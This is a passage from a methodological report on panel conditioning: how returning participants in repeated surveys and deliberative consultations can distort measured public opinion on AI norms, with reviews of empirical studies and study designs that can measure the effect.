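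This helps to reconcile the survey with the work of Binswanger and colleagues, who found no systematic shift in preferences and concluded that conditioning is not a serious problem even for difficult questions. They may be right about a questionnaire as a whole. Most of the opinions Halpern-Manners tested also showed no detectable shift, and those that moved had no common direction. But the institute in the invented example wants to know about one particular statement, which could be one of the exceptions even if there is no systematic effect.

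### Panels in Australia and Germany

Pennay and colleagues examined whether repeated questioning improves the quality of people's answers, as the cognitive stimulus account predicts. They followed 1,333 members of Life in Australia, a panel recruited by random sampling. These members had answered an annual survey on social cohesion four times, from July 2018 to July 2021.

They tested validity with five pairs of questions, each pair meant to measure one underlying attitude, and estimated how much of the variation in people's answers that attitude could explain. If people had thought about the subject between rounds and reached a settled view, this share should have risen. It rose for two attitudes, one concerning social justice and the other the acceptance of immigrants and minorities. It stayed about the same for belonging and political participation, and fell for people's sense of worth.

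The last of these may have little to do with the panel. The two questions on sense of worth asked how satisfied people were with their finances and how happy they had been over the past year. Two of the four rounds took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the two could easily have changed in different directions.

People's answers didn't become clearly more stable either. Pennay and colleagues measured how closely each round's answers matched those of the round before on 28 further items. The match improved over time on 15 items and worsened on 13, but only two of the improvements and three of the declines were significant. On average, people gave the same answer in all four rounds to 10.7 of the 28 questions. Some of that stability was probably habit, because on questions with a five-point scale, people most often repeated plain agreement or its equivalent, which the researchers take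 as a likely sign that people were taking shortcuts.

For the third test, the researchers chose 13 questions, mostly about immigration, on which people might want to make a good impression. They scored the answers so that a higher number meant a more socially desirable answer. The average rose from 3.28 to 3.39, whereas it should have fallen if experience makes people franker. Over the three years, 42.5% of participants moved towards socially desirable answers on balance, 22.5% moved away from them, and the rest showed no net change.

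Because the study had no fresh participants, it can't show whether these people had become more anxious to please or Australians had become more favourable to immigration. Most of the rise came in the last round. A score of 3.39 from a new random sample in July 2021 would have meant the rise was a true change, whereas a score of 3.28 would have pointed to conditioning. Pennay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out real changes in attitude.

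They do have some support from Germany. In a study separate from their work on shortcuts, Kraemer and colleagues examined the GESIS Panel, a randomly recruited panel surveyed every three months. According to Pennay and colleagues' summary, Kraemer's team compared people answering 23 sensitive questions for the first time with people who had also answered them a year earlier. They expected the experienced group to skip fewer questions, but it skipped more, which they read as a sign that experience may have made people more concerned about appearances. They also compared three groups that had joined at different times and found that "don't know" answers did not fall with experience.

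Skipping a question is only indirect evidence of wanting to look good, since people also skip questions out of boredom. And in the General Social Survey, returning participants were less likely to withhold their income or phone details. An interviewer conducts that survey, and a person who has met the interviewer before, or at least been through the interview, may have more reason to relax than someone who has filled in another form on a screen. None of these studies tested that explanation.

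### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set up their comparisons. The table leaves out Bartels's study, which covers several surveys.

| Study | Time between rounds | Earlier exposure | Who was compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amaya and colleagues, experiment | Six extra news surveys in about nine months | At least one survey on news | Two random groups, plus new recruits |
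| Partheymüller and colleagues | Irregular, grouped around elections | Up to 22 rounds | More and less experienced members |
| Halpern-Manners, General Social Survey | Two years | One interview | Returning and fresh participants |
| Pennay and colleagues | One year | Up to three earlier rounds | The same people over time |
| Kraemer and colleagues, sensitive questions | One year | One earlier round | Two entry groups |

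The studies also measured different outcomes. The Austrian researchers looked at whether experience made people answer more carelessly and found no sign that it did. In the General Social Survey, the content of people's answers shifted. A panel could easily show both results, with participants answering as carefully as before while their opinions drift away from the public's.

*Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies* (Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff, 2020), a systematic overview of research on sensitive questions, combined 154 comparisons of experienced and new participants from 19 reports. The average effect was very small and not significant, for questions about behaviour and for questions about attitudes. But this average counts shifts towards respectable answers as negative and shifts away from them as positive, so large effects in opposite directions cancel out. Some of the studies did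 find medium or strong effects, in both directions. Only 38 comparisons, from seven studies, were about attitudes.

An average effect may still hide differences between behaviour and attitudes. A survey can remind people to do something they already meant to do, such as register to vote, but attitudes have to change in some other way, such as through reflection. The subject of the question also matters. Party affiliation barely changed on Pew's panel, perhaps because most Americans have had plenty of time to decide which party they prefer. Knowledge questions seem more prone to conditioning. Bilgen and Dutwin (2023), in the NORC research brief *Panel Conditioning*, single them out in a review of earlier work, although a study of NORC's own AmeriSpeak panel found no significant effect even on political knowledge.

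Bilgen and Dutwin also say that conditioning is not even a minor concern in panels that serve many clients. NORC and Pew were both assessing panels they run themselves, so they have an interest in the answer. To Pew's credit, it published the gaps that fit poorly with its headline finding.

Longer gaps between rounds seem to weaken the effect. Burgard and colleagues found smaller differences when more time had passed, and this pattern was somewhat stronger for attitudes than for behaviour. In his experiment on deviant behaviour, Halpern-Manners also found a smaller effect when people answered again after a year rather than a month. But he still found an effect in the General Social Survey after a gap of two years, so waiting does not eliminate it.

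The number of rounds is a poorer guide to the size of the effect. Burgard and colleagues found no sign that more interviews produced larger effects, but this is limited evidence because about half of their comparisons involved people with only one earlier interview. In the British Household Panel, answers became more consistent the second time people were asked, but not after that. On Pew's panel, by contrast, the gap in following current affairs appeared between people who had all answered before. If most of an effect appears with the first repeat, comparing people in their fifth and twentieth rounds will miss it. The Austrian analysis has this weakness because it looked for a steady change with each extra round.

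Attrition can also hide a conditioning effect. Suppose repeated surveys make people less inclined to say they follow the news, while the people who follow it least drop out. The two effects could cancel out, and the panel would look unaffected. Researchers have dealt with this using methods including weighting and the formal tests Das, Toepoel and van Soest developed to separate attrition from conditioning. Weights and statistical controls work only if they account for whatever makes people stay. In Austria, age predicted how many rounds people completed and political interest didn't, which makes the problem look manageable there. In a consultation about AI, interest in AI might well predict who stays, and few organisers would have an outside figure for that interest to weight by.

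### From politics to AI norms

Asking the same people about chatbots every two months resembles Pew's experiment, in which the frequently asked group received six more surveys on one subject in about nine months. That experiment is therefore a better guide to such a panel than the null results from panels whose topic changes from one survey to the next. It suggests that groups' answers can differ by several points even when everyone has answered before. The affected questions were about habits, though, so it doesn't show that the same would happen with opinions.

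In the General Social Survey, some opinions shifted after a single interview, even on subjects that people have argued about for decades. The hypothetical ten-point effect would be at the top of the range that Halpern-Manners found for opinion questions. An organiser with no evidence about her own participants would do better to expect smaller shifts on most questions and a few larger ones that are hard to predict. Changes in "don't know" answers and in participants' knowledge are easier to predict, although neither appeared in every study.

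If repeated questioning changes unfamiliar opinions more than familiar ones, opinions about AI should move more than the opinions in these studies. The stability of party affiliation is consistent with this, but none of the studies compared familiar and unfamiliar opinions while keeping everything else the same. Binswanger and colleagues chose difficult questions, which should have made a shift more likely, yet they found no systematic shift in preferences. Neither result is much of a guide to how answers would change on a question as unusual as how reticent a chatbot should be about euthanasia.

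Pew's defence of its lower figures also doesn't apply to questions about AI norms. Whether someone follows the news is a matter of fact, and a researcher could in principle use her browsing history to find out which of her answers was more accurate. But no record shows whether she is right that an AI system should keep its moral opinions to itself. If returning participants answer that question differently, an organiser can argue at most that the new answers are more considered, not that they are more accurate.

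Some AI consultations could produce larger conditioning effects than an ordinary questionnaire does. Participants on Remesh vote on other people's statements, and participants wrote criteria for a good answer for OpenAI, but Pew's panel members did neither. The panels in this section don't show how much these tasks add to the effect.

The election and social panels also offer little evidence on differences between countries. They come from the United States, Europe and Australia, and most of the studies that Burgard and colleagues collected are American. Global Dialogues recruits worldwide, including in places where people may have more reason to be careful about what they tell a stranger, or less experience of opinion surveys. Repeated participation could therefore build trust faster in some regions than in others, and an organiser who applied an American estimate of panel conditioning everywhere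 could mistake the difference for a regional shift in values.

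## How returning participants can make AI norms seem to shift

Researchers who want AI systems to learn from people's moral judgements need to know whether those judgements are stable. A team centred on Duke University tested this by giving people the same choices about kidney transplants several times within two weeks. The results show how much one person's answers vary, but not how much of that variation came from the repeated asking, or how it would affect a consultation's totals.

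### The same kidney choices in ten sessions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions included details such as the years of life a patient would gain, the number of dependants and the time spent on the waiting list. Each session contained 60 questions, and participants could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

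The team recruited on Prolific and accepted only people who had completed at least 50 earlier tasks there, so nobody was new to online studies. It excluded anyone who had taken part in its previous kidney research. The first experiment had 30 participants and the second had 82. The results cover the 19 and 52 participants, respectively, who gave at least half of the 600 answers requested.

For each repeated pair of patients, the researchers counted how often each person made their usual choice. In the second experiment, people did so more than 99% of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three that divided the group. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

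Those percentages make people look more consistent than they would in a consultation, where an organiser typically has only two answers from each person. Someone who picks Patient A 17 times out of 20 departs from her usual choice 15% of the time, but two of her answers drawn at random would differ about 27% of the time. The averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report suggest that two answers from the same person on a divisive pair would differ about one time in five.

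Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers varied. On the three divisive pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice than over the others, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one pair. People also wavered more when their other answers implied that they rated the two patients about equally. Someone who stays similarly torn about whether a chatbot should give its opinion on euthanasia could agree with the invented statement in January and disagree in March.

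Wavering of this kind need not change a consultation's average, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Boerstler and colleagues analysed how consistent individuals were, but not whether the group's views changed between the first and tenth sessions. The important question for an organiser is whether more switches go in one direction than the other.

### Drift or random inconsistency

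The researchers also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice across every possible comparison. In the second experiment, the predictions matched 80% of the time on average. They matched 89% of the time for an invented decision-maker who always followed the same rules.

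Boerstler and colleagues took the gap as evidence that people changed how they made decisions from one session to the next. But the invented decision-maker applied its priorities the same way every time. A person whose priorities stayed the same, but who answered close calls differently on different days, would also fall short of 89%. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a change in how people decide from random inconsistency.

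A larger follow-up offers a better test. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to complete five sessions of 60 choices, usually about two days apart. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, these people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of options, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

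Agreement between the models from two sessions fell as the gap between the sessions grew. If the inconsistency were purely random, agreement should be the same whether the sessions were two days apart or eight. The correlation between gap and agreement was only −0.12, but with this many sessions it is very unlikely to be chance. Some of it could reflect differences between people, since those who spread their sessions out may have been less consistent to begin with.

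About half of the 404 people answered the repeated pairs fairly consistently, and part of the drift was that these people relied more heavily on whichever detail mattered most to them as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have got tired and stopped reading everything, or may have worked out what they cared about. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices look the same in both.

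Another 153 people were inconsistent in both their answers and the models fitted to them. The researchers report that the weights these people gave to different details shifted strongly over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the size of the shift. However, their measure adds up all the changes since the first session, so it can't fall even when someone alternates between the same two positions. It shows that these people's weights changed a lot, but not that they changed in a consistent direction.

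The inconsistency made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the inconsistent group than for the most consistent people. Some of that is unavoidable, because no model can predict random choices. But a network trained on one session of an inconsistent person's choices also made more errors as that person went on answering in later sessions. This trend was significant for three of the four sessions used for training and narrowly missed significance for the other.

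Neither study shows how much of the change was caused by repeated questioning. Everyone in the results had been answering from the first session, so there was no comparison group of people who had joined at the start but hadn't yet been asked anything. Outside events are unlikely to change what people think about kidney allocation in two weeks, but people may waver on a close call simply because it is close. People who stayed for several sessions may also differ from the two-thirds who passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three.

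### What the average of a mixed round measures

Suppose an organiser did know the conditioning effect. Its influence on the published result would then depend on how many of the participants were returning:

*round's average = population average + share returning × (conditioning effect + selection difference)*

The population average is the average answer people would give if they had never been consulted. The *selection difference* is how far the returning participants would have differed from that average even without earlier consultations, because of who chose to come back. The formula combines fresh and returning participants, weighting each group by its share of the round. Fresh participants match the population if the institute samples them well. Returning participants differ from it by the conditioning effect plus the selection difference.

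In the invented consultation, 50% agreed with the statement in January. Suppose that opinion outside the consultation stays the same, 60% of the March participants are returning, the conditioning effect is eight points, and there is no selection difference. The March result is 50 + 0.6 × 8, or 54.8%. In two simple random samples of 1,000 people, an apparent rise of 4.8 points would just pass the usual test of statistical significance, so passing the test does not rule out conditioning as the cause.

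If agreement in the population really fell by five points, to 45%, the institute would record 49.8% and report that opinion had held steady. This may be the more harmful mistake, because people have little reason to investigate when a result shows no change.

When every round includes returning participants, the trend is correct if their share and the conditioning effect both stay the same, because each result is too high by the same amount. But if conditioning raises returning participants' agreement by eight points and their share grows from 20% to 60%, overall agreement appears to rise by 3.2 points. Their share could grow without the organiser choosing it, for instance if a recruitment platform runs short of new people.

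An eight-point selection difference with no conditioning would give the same 54.8%. Adding a refreshment sample doesn't automatically separate selection from conditioning. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (2026) notes that an established method of correcting for attrition with these samples assumes there is no conditioning.

### Undecided people and apparent consensus

A fall in "don't know" answers can also distort a mixed round, and it is easy to misread as a change of opinion. Suppose that in January, 40 of 100 people favour a rule that AI systems should keep their moral opinions to themselves, 30 oppose it, and 30 don't know. All 100 return in March. Being asked in January has led 15 of the undecided to take sides, ten in favour and five against, and everyone else answers as before.

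| Answer | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| Favour | 40 | 50 |
| Oppose | 30 | 35 |
| Don't know | 30 | 15 |
| Favour, as a share of those with a view | 57.1% | 58.8% |

The institute could announce that half of the public now backs the rule, although support has barely moved among people with a view. Both figures are correct. The first measures how many people will say they support the rule, and the second measures how opinion divides among those who have one, though that group differs slightly between the two months.

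If returning participants made up only 60% of the March round and the rest were new, the result would be 46% in favour, 33% opposed and 21% undecided. Support would seem to have risen by six points. The fall in "don't know" answers would be a clue to the cause, but only if the institute publishes those figures.

Some people with no opinion tick a box at random instead of saying so. When they later form a view, a majority can grow without anyone on the other side changing their mind. Suppose 100 people would split 80 to 20 in favour of a statement if they all thought about it. In the first round, in January, 60 have thought about it, and 48 of them agree. The other 40 guess, and about 20 of them agree, making a total of about 68. That round prompts the guessers to think about the statement, and by March, 80 people agree.

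An institute could easily read this as growing consensus. Suppose it describes a statement as having "broad agreement" once 75% of participants accept it. If 60% of participants returned in March and nothing changed outside the consultation, the result would be 75.2%, just over the threshold. Random answers bring a majority closer to an even split, so removing them makes the majority larger. On a question that divides people evenly, removing them leaves the total unchanged.

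The kidney studies don't test this possibility, because they measured how much participants agreed with one another across all sessions combined, not whether agreement grew. On a question with a scale, returning participants whose views had hardened could instead make the public look polarised.

### Four years of interviews with museum staff

A study of Chinese science museums shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. In *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed museum practitioners about AI every year from 2023 to 2026. The same interviewer used the same guide for each interview, which lasted about an hour. The group shrank from 23 people to 19.

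In 2023, resistance to AI in exhibits was common throughout the interviews. One collection researcher asked who would be accountable for an AI-written label. By 2025, resistance no longer dominated, and people talked more about where to use AI and who should check its output. A museum director (P5) said in 2023 that AI should not be integrated into museums, but in 2025 called its contribution to science communication "undeniable".

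Meng and colleagues warn that the interviews themselves may have contributed to the change. People who knew they would be asked about AI every year may have paid more attention to it, rehearsed a story about how their views had developed, or wanted to give the interviewer a coherent account of growth. The researchers worked in human-computer interaction and AI, and they acknowledge that participants may have given answers that people in those fields seemed likely to value.

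The study also lost a sceptical participant when the collection researcher who had asked about accountability left before the 2025 interviews. The only other collection researcher left too. Both had moved to careers outside the field, for reasons unrelated to AI. This left no collection researchers in the group, and Meng and colleagues accept that their absence may have made resistance seem to decline more than it did.

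Attrition can't explain most of the change, though. If all 23 people had opposed AI in 2023 and nobody had changed their mind, the 19 who remained would all still have opposed it. P5 took part every year, so that change happened within one person. It remains unclear how much the interviews contributed to the change and how much of it would have happened anyway.

There were good reasons for a real change in practitioners' views. In 2024, they complained that an AI exhibit took three to five seconds to respond, by which time children had walked away. In 2025, they said the delays had become less disruptive. Generative AI was also becoming a normal part of life over the same period. Meng and colleagues say their design can't separate these influences.

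Some of the softening may have been a change in what people were willing to say. One younger participant admitted in 2023 to wanting to try AI but not daring to say so at work. Others may have felt the same but not told the interviewer until a later year. If so, the earlier answers exaggerated the resistance, and the later ones were more honest.

Some participants in the 2026 interviews had started to ask what the exhibits were for, which also doesn't fit a simple story of people talking themselves into approval. One said children remembered less about an object after an elaborate installation than after reading an ordinary label. An annual score for "acceptance of AI" would not have shown this new kind of doubt.

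Meng and colleagues chose not to replace the people who left, because they wanted to follow the same individuals. That suits a study of how particular people's accounts develop. An organiser who wanted to know whether museum staff in general had softened would also need to interview some who had never taken part.

### Tracking polls and panels on AI

Several organisations now track attitudes to AI by questioning standing panels, so returning participants could also affect these larger-scale trends. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The 2026 figure comes from 3,488 members of its American Trends Panel, many of whom had probably answered questions about AI before.

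Conditioning is unlikely to account for most of that 15-point rise. Members of a standing panel had already taken surveys at both dates, so the effect would have to have grown by 15 points over five years to produce the whole increase. The largest gap Halpern-Manners reported on an opinion question in the General Social Survey was about ten points. Conditioning could still explain a smaller part of the rise, especially if Pew's members have answered more questions about AI as the subject has become more prominent.

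Smaller changes over shorter periods are harder to interpret. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of a US panel, in February and March and in June and July, each with about 1,300 people. It breaks the answers down by party, age and use of AI. Separating the people who had also answered the earlier survey from those who had not would help readers judge a change of three or four points between the surveys.

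In a Finnish study of AI at work, *Social comparison contributes to work exhaustion*, the number of participants fell from 2,109 to 1,680 and then 1,479 over a year. The researchers compared the people who stayed with those who left and found no major deviations. This comparison is useful evidence about attrition but not about conditioning, because the follow-up surveys went to people who had answered the first one. If repeated questions about AI had changed everyone's answers in the same way, the comparison would not have shown it.

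Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues surveyed a US sample about generative AI six times, every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. This schedule is closer to that of Global Dialogues, and their analysis is still in progress. Trends in attitudes to AI are much easier to find than comparisons between returning and new participants, which would show whether repeated questioning had contributed to those trends.

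An odd trend in a panel can have causes other than conditioning. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of participants who classed one use of AI as cheating fell from 66.7% to 38.9% and then rose to 69.6% over three rounds. The researchers suggest that a period of experimentation was followed by a return to stricter standards. Conditioning could explain this pattern only if repeated questioning pushed people one way and then back. Chance is a more obvious explanation, because the percentages would fit groups as small as 21, 18 and 23 people.

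### When the norm follows the numbers

A consultation may affect how AI systems behave more directly than a poll does. OpenAI, for example, changed its Model Spec after collecting public input. If a developer revises a norm after every round, an error in one round can affect what people experience before the next.

Suppose the institute asks in each round whether AI systems should be more reticent about moral questions than they are now. A developer agrees to tighten its rule whenever more than 52% say yes. The public is evenly divided, but returning participants raise the result by the same 4.8 points as before, to 54.8%. The developer tightens the rule, which it would not have done if all the participants had been new.

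The stricter rule satisfies some of the people who wanted more reticence, so agreement in the population falls to 49%. The institute records 53.8%, so the developer tightens the rule again. The developer keeps tightening it until agreement in the population drops to 47.2% or lower, because above that level the recorded figure still exceeds 52%. By then, the developer has tightened the rule at least twice, and most of the public doesn't want it any tighter.

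The process would stop there if people judged the rule by a fixed idea of how reticent a chatbot should be. But if they came to see each new version as normal, opinion might return to an even split before every round. The developer would then keep tightening the rule indefinitely in response to a conditioning effect that stayed the same size.

If the developer acts on an inflated result, public opinion could also shift to match it. After a year of using reticent chatbots, people who have never been consulted may come to expect reticence and tell the institute so. Fresh and returning participants would then give similar answers, which would look like evidence that conditioning had never been a problem, even though the original result was inflated.

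An organiser could also use early answers to decide what to ask next. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose moral preferences settled only after the first few questions. They compared choosing each new question based on earlier answers with choosing it at random. The adaptive methods sometimes recovered well, but they did no better than random questions, or did worse, when preferences changed drastically and the choices involved many details. In those cases, the methods were still relying on answers that no longer reflected the simulated person's preferences.

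These simulations and invented figures are not evidence that any developer has revised a norm because of panel conditioning. The risk also depends on how the developer uses the results. If it acts only on the change since the previous round, a constant conditioning effect misleads it once, in the first round that includes returning participants. If it acts whenever support passes a fixed threshold, the same effect can mislead it in every round that includes them.

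## Planning rounds so that the effect can be measured

Once a developer has tightened a rule because of an inflated result, it is usually too late to find out what inflated it. Later analysis cannot compare new and returning participants if the institute kept no record of who had taken part before, or put the question only to people who had already answered it. The organiser has to plan for that comparison before the first round.

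### Decide what the programme should estimate

If the institute wants to know what the public thinks now about chatbots that keep their moral opinions to themselves, it needs to ask people it hasn't consulted before. To find out who changes their mind, it has to go back to the same people. If it wants to know what people think once they have reflected, earlier participation may be part of the method and not a fault in it. In that case everyone should get the same opportunity to reflect, because a round that mixes people consulted once with people consulted five times doesn't measure any particular degree of reflection. The institute should write down which of these three aims its headline figure is meant to serve.

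### Choose whom to invite

| Who takes part | Cost | Precision of measured change | Exposure to conditioning | Ability to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fresh participants | High with random sampling, lower on a platform with plenty of members | Lowest | Little, apart from surveys taken elsewhere | None |
| Only returning participants | Low, once they have joined | Highest | Greatest | None, unless a lottery varies what they see |
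| Returning participants plus a refreshment sample | Medium | Medium to high | Partial | Good, if the organiser can deal with attrition |
| Rotating panel | Medium, with regular recruitment | Medium to high | Partial, and steady once the rotation is full | Good in every round, with the same condition |

Fresh participants can cost much more to recruit than returning ones. Kostadintcheva, Kuha and Sturgis studied a randomly recruited British panel in *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025). Only 7% to 10% of the people invited to a first survey online completed it, even for a £10 voucher. About half of the panel members invited to a typical later survey answered it. At those rates, 1,000 fresh participants would take at least 10,000 invitations, and 1,000 returning ones about 2,000. The difference should be smaller on Prolific, because members have already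 agreed to take surveys.

Bringing back the same participants also makes the estimate of change more precise, although the added precision does not reduce conditioning. With 1,000 different people in each round and opinion near 50%, the change between rounds has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. If the same 1,000 people answer twice and one in five gives a different answer the second time, the margin falls to about 2.8 points, because most of the differences between people are the same in both rounds and cancel out.

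Most recurring AI consultations can sensibly combine returning participants with a refreshment sample, though a rotating panel is better if the programme will run for years. The organiser should plan more than one refreshment sample. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* shows that a single sample generally leaves a range of possible conditioning effects when nothing is known about why people dropped out. A second sample at a later round can narrow that range to a single estimate, but only if the organiser also uses entry questions and makes an assumption about how selection works.

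Fresh participants also have to be comparable from round to round, and quotas don't guarantee this. In *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026) prove that setting the same quotas before and after an event can increase bias, for instance when some quotas are harder to fill the second time. If a consultation has to advertise again and message people directly to fill its places in one region, it may get a different sort of participant there, even if it meets its quotas for age and sex. For online samples, Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe recommend sending invitations in randomly ordered batches and enforcing the quotas within each batch.

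A short gap between rounds leaves less time for other events to change opinion, as Bertoli and colleagues point out, but Hillygus and Snell cite research in which conditioning was more common when the gap was a month or less. A longer gap has a drawback too, since Kostadintcheva and colleagues found that people were less likely to respond the more days had passed since their last invitation. An organiser who can't decide between gaps could randomly assign people to start in January or March, then ask everyone again in May.

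### Let a lottery decide who has answered before

By drawing lots, an organiser can avoid comparing people who chose to come back with people who never had to make that choice.

In randomised re-invitation, the institute invites a random half of its January participants in March, then invites both halves in May. If the two halves give different answers in May, the likely cause is the extra round in March. This design costs almost nothing, but because everyone in the comparison has answered at least once, it can't detect an effect that appears in full after the first consultation, as most of the gain in consistency did in the British Household Panel. Pew Research Center's experiment with news questions had the same limitation.

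Randomised question exposure can detect such an effect. Everyone takes part in January, but the institute randomly assigns some people to see the statement about AI systems and the rest to answer questions on another topic, such as public transport. In March everyone sees the statement. Both groups have taken a survey by then, but only one has answered questions about AI, so the difference between their March answers measures the effect of the earlier AI questions alone. To include the effect of getting used to the surveys, the institute would need a third random group that it recruits in January but doesn't question until March.

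Kraemer and colleagues used this design in their German experiment on survey shortcuts. According to *Mechanisms of Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Studies*, they changed the topic of the filler questionnaire each time so that no single topic could account for the results. On a platform such as Remesh, the two groups would also need separate sessions, because otherwise the transport group would read the other group's opinions about AI.

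Random assignment makes the groups alike only at the start, because different kinds of people may drop out of each. Suppose the institute assigns 1,000 people to the AI questionnaire and 1,000 to the transport questionnaire in January. Half of each group would agree with the statement, and nobody changes their mind. In the AI group, people who agree found the questions more interesting, so 70% of them return in March, compared with 50% of those who disagree. Agreement among those who return is therefore 58% (350 of 600). In the transport group, 60% of each side return, and agreement is 50%. The institute would report an eight-point conditioning effect when there was none. It couldn't detect the problem by comparing how many people returned, because 600 did in each group.

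Losses large enough to cause this are normal. In the German experiment, 2,589 people took part but only 1,031 completed all six rounds, and Kraemer (2022) analysed those 1,031. Kostadintcheva and colleagues found that people were less likely to respond after a survey that was long or that they hadn't enjoyed, so the filler questionnaire should be about as long and as interesting as the real one. Both groups should get the same payment and reminders. The analyst should keep people in the group they were assigned to by lottery, even if they skipped a round, and publish each group's return rate.

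### Ask different questions in each round

Bertoli and colleagues propose a design in which nobody answers the same question twice. This design, which they call the dual randomized survey, is meant to measure the effect of an event whose date is known in advance, such as a political debate. For the institute, the event could be a developer switching its chatbot to a stricter rule on moral opinions.

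The organiser prepares two questionnaires, A and B, and contacts people who seem likely to answer both. Each person is randomly assigned one questionnaire before the event and gets the other after it. The organiser drops anyone who didn't complete both, then compares the answers to A from before the event with those from after it. Both sets come from people who were willing to complete two questionnaires, and none of them had seen A before answering it.

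If dropping out is unrelated to the order, about half of those who remain should have had A first. Among 800 people, a split more uneven than about 372 to 428 would suggest that the two are related. An even split doesn't rule this out, as the transport example shows, so Bertoli and colleagues also recommend checking whether the two groups have similar characteristics.

Questionnaire B must not affect the answers to A. This is hard in an AI consultation because almost anything else the organiser would want to ask could also make people think about AI. With this design, the organiser also can't tell which individuals changed their minds, and the estimates are less precise than those from an ordinary panel of the same size.

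Bertoli and colleagues simulated this trade-off for an event that raised answers by an average of five points on a 100-point scale. They assumed 20% of people in an ordinary panel would repeat their first answer. With 1,000 participants, the panel was the better choice. The dual design became more reliable at about 3,500, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the error from repeated answers. If fewer than 10% of people repeated their answers, the panel did better even with 10,000 participants. The dual design was better with as few as 2,000 if more than 30% did.

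These results favour an ordinary panel for a consultation of about 1,000 people, especially because Rettig and Struminskaya's measure of memory suggests that few people repeat a remembered answer after four months. But the simulations included only one form of conditioning. If answering the first questionnaire shifted opinions towards agreement, as in the invented example, the panel's error could be larger.

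The dual design avoids conditioning but doesn't measure it. The institute could do both by drawing lots again in the second round, so that half of the people who had A first get A again and the rest get B, and likewise for those who had B first. Comparing people seeing A for the second time with those seeing it for the first time in that round would give the conditioning effect. Comparing first-time answers across the two rounds would give the change in opinion. This needs more participants, since each comparison uses only some of them.

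### When participants also deliberate

A consultation that includes discussion has to distinguish the effect of the discussion from that of the questionnaire before it. The usual designs do this only in part. openDemocracy describes a deliberative poll with questionnaires at the initial interview, on arrival and at the end. The change from first to last includes whatever people learned between the interview and the event. Comparing participants with a control group that answers twice without deliberating, as Grönlund describes in *Experimental methods*, removes any effect of the first questionnaire that is the same in both groups. The comparison doesn't show how large that effect was, or whether the questionnaire made people more responsive to the discussion.

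A control group is still much better than none. In the experiments that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses, the spread of answers in the control groups consistently narrowed, although their members hadn't deliberated. Without those groups, an organiser might have credited the discussion with bringing people's answers closer together. The narrowing could have come from answering twice or from something else that happened in the meantime.

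In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon published a design that can separate these effects. A lottery assigns people to four groups, which differ in whether they get the first questionnaire and whether they deliberate. Everyone answers a final questionnaire. The percentages below are invented.

| First questionnaire | Deliberation | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 68% |
| Yes | No | 55% |
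| No | Yes | 60% |
| No | No | 50% |

Deliberation raises agreement by ten points among people who did not answer the first questionnaire, and the questionnaire alone raises it by five. Together they raise it by 18 points, three more than the sum of their separate effects, because answering the questionnaire also makes people more responsive to the discussion. An organiser with only the two groups that answered beforehand would estimate the effect of deliberation at 13 points. An organiser with no control group would see agreement rise from 50% to 68% and estimate the effect at 18 points.

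Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, argue that an effect is harder to explain away when it appears in several independent comparisons. In this example, deliberation raises agreement both with and without the first questionnaire. MRC CBU's *Solomon's four group design*, a statistics note from a Cambridge research unit, outlines an analysis that begins by testing whether the effect of the treatment depends on the earlier questionnaire. For that test to reliably detect the three-point difference in the example, the institute would need about 8,700 people in each of the four groups. Finding no difference among a few hundred people is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. People who talk in the same small group also influence one another, which increases the required sample further.

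Some evidence suggests that the first questionnaire does little harm. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* reports that Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found in 2021 that measuring an outcome before a treatment greatly improved precision without biasing the estimated treatment effects. Its abstract notes that theirs was the only empirical study to support the wider move to such designs. The finding also concerns the difference between treated and untreated people. If a first questionnaire raised agreement by five points in both groups, that difference would not change, but the final level of support published by a consultation would still be five points too high.

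### Keep records from the first round

The organiser can't reconstruct most of the necessary records later, so she should collect them from the start:

- a pseudonymous identifier that stays the same in every round, so that she can recognise a returning participant without using their name
- every invitation and completion, with dates, including the invitations that people ignored
- the questions each person saw, with the exact wording and order, and any statements by other participants that they read or voted on
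- how each person was recruited, including the platform, the payment and any direct message
- their answers at entry, including how often they use chatbots and how interested they are in AI
- roughly how many surveys they have taken elsewhere, and how many were about AI
- a few *control items*, which are questions on fixed facts, such as country of birth, whose answers taking part can't change

If returning and fresh participants differ on the control items, the two groups probably differed from the start. Similar answers make this less likely but don't rule it out, because two groups can match on country of birth and still differ in how they feel about chatbots. The organiser of a randomised-exposure experiment can't check this by asking the main question at entry, because that would expose everyone to it. Questions about interest in AI are closer to the subject, but they might also prompt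 some reflection, so every group should get them.

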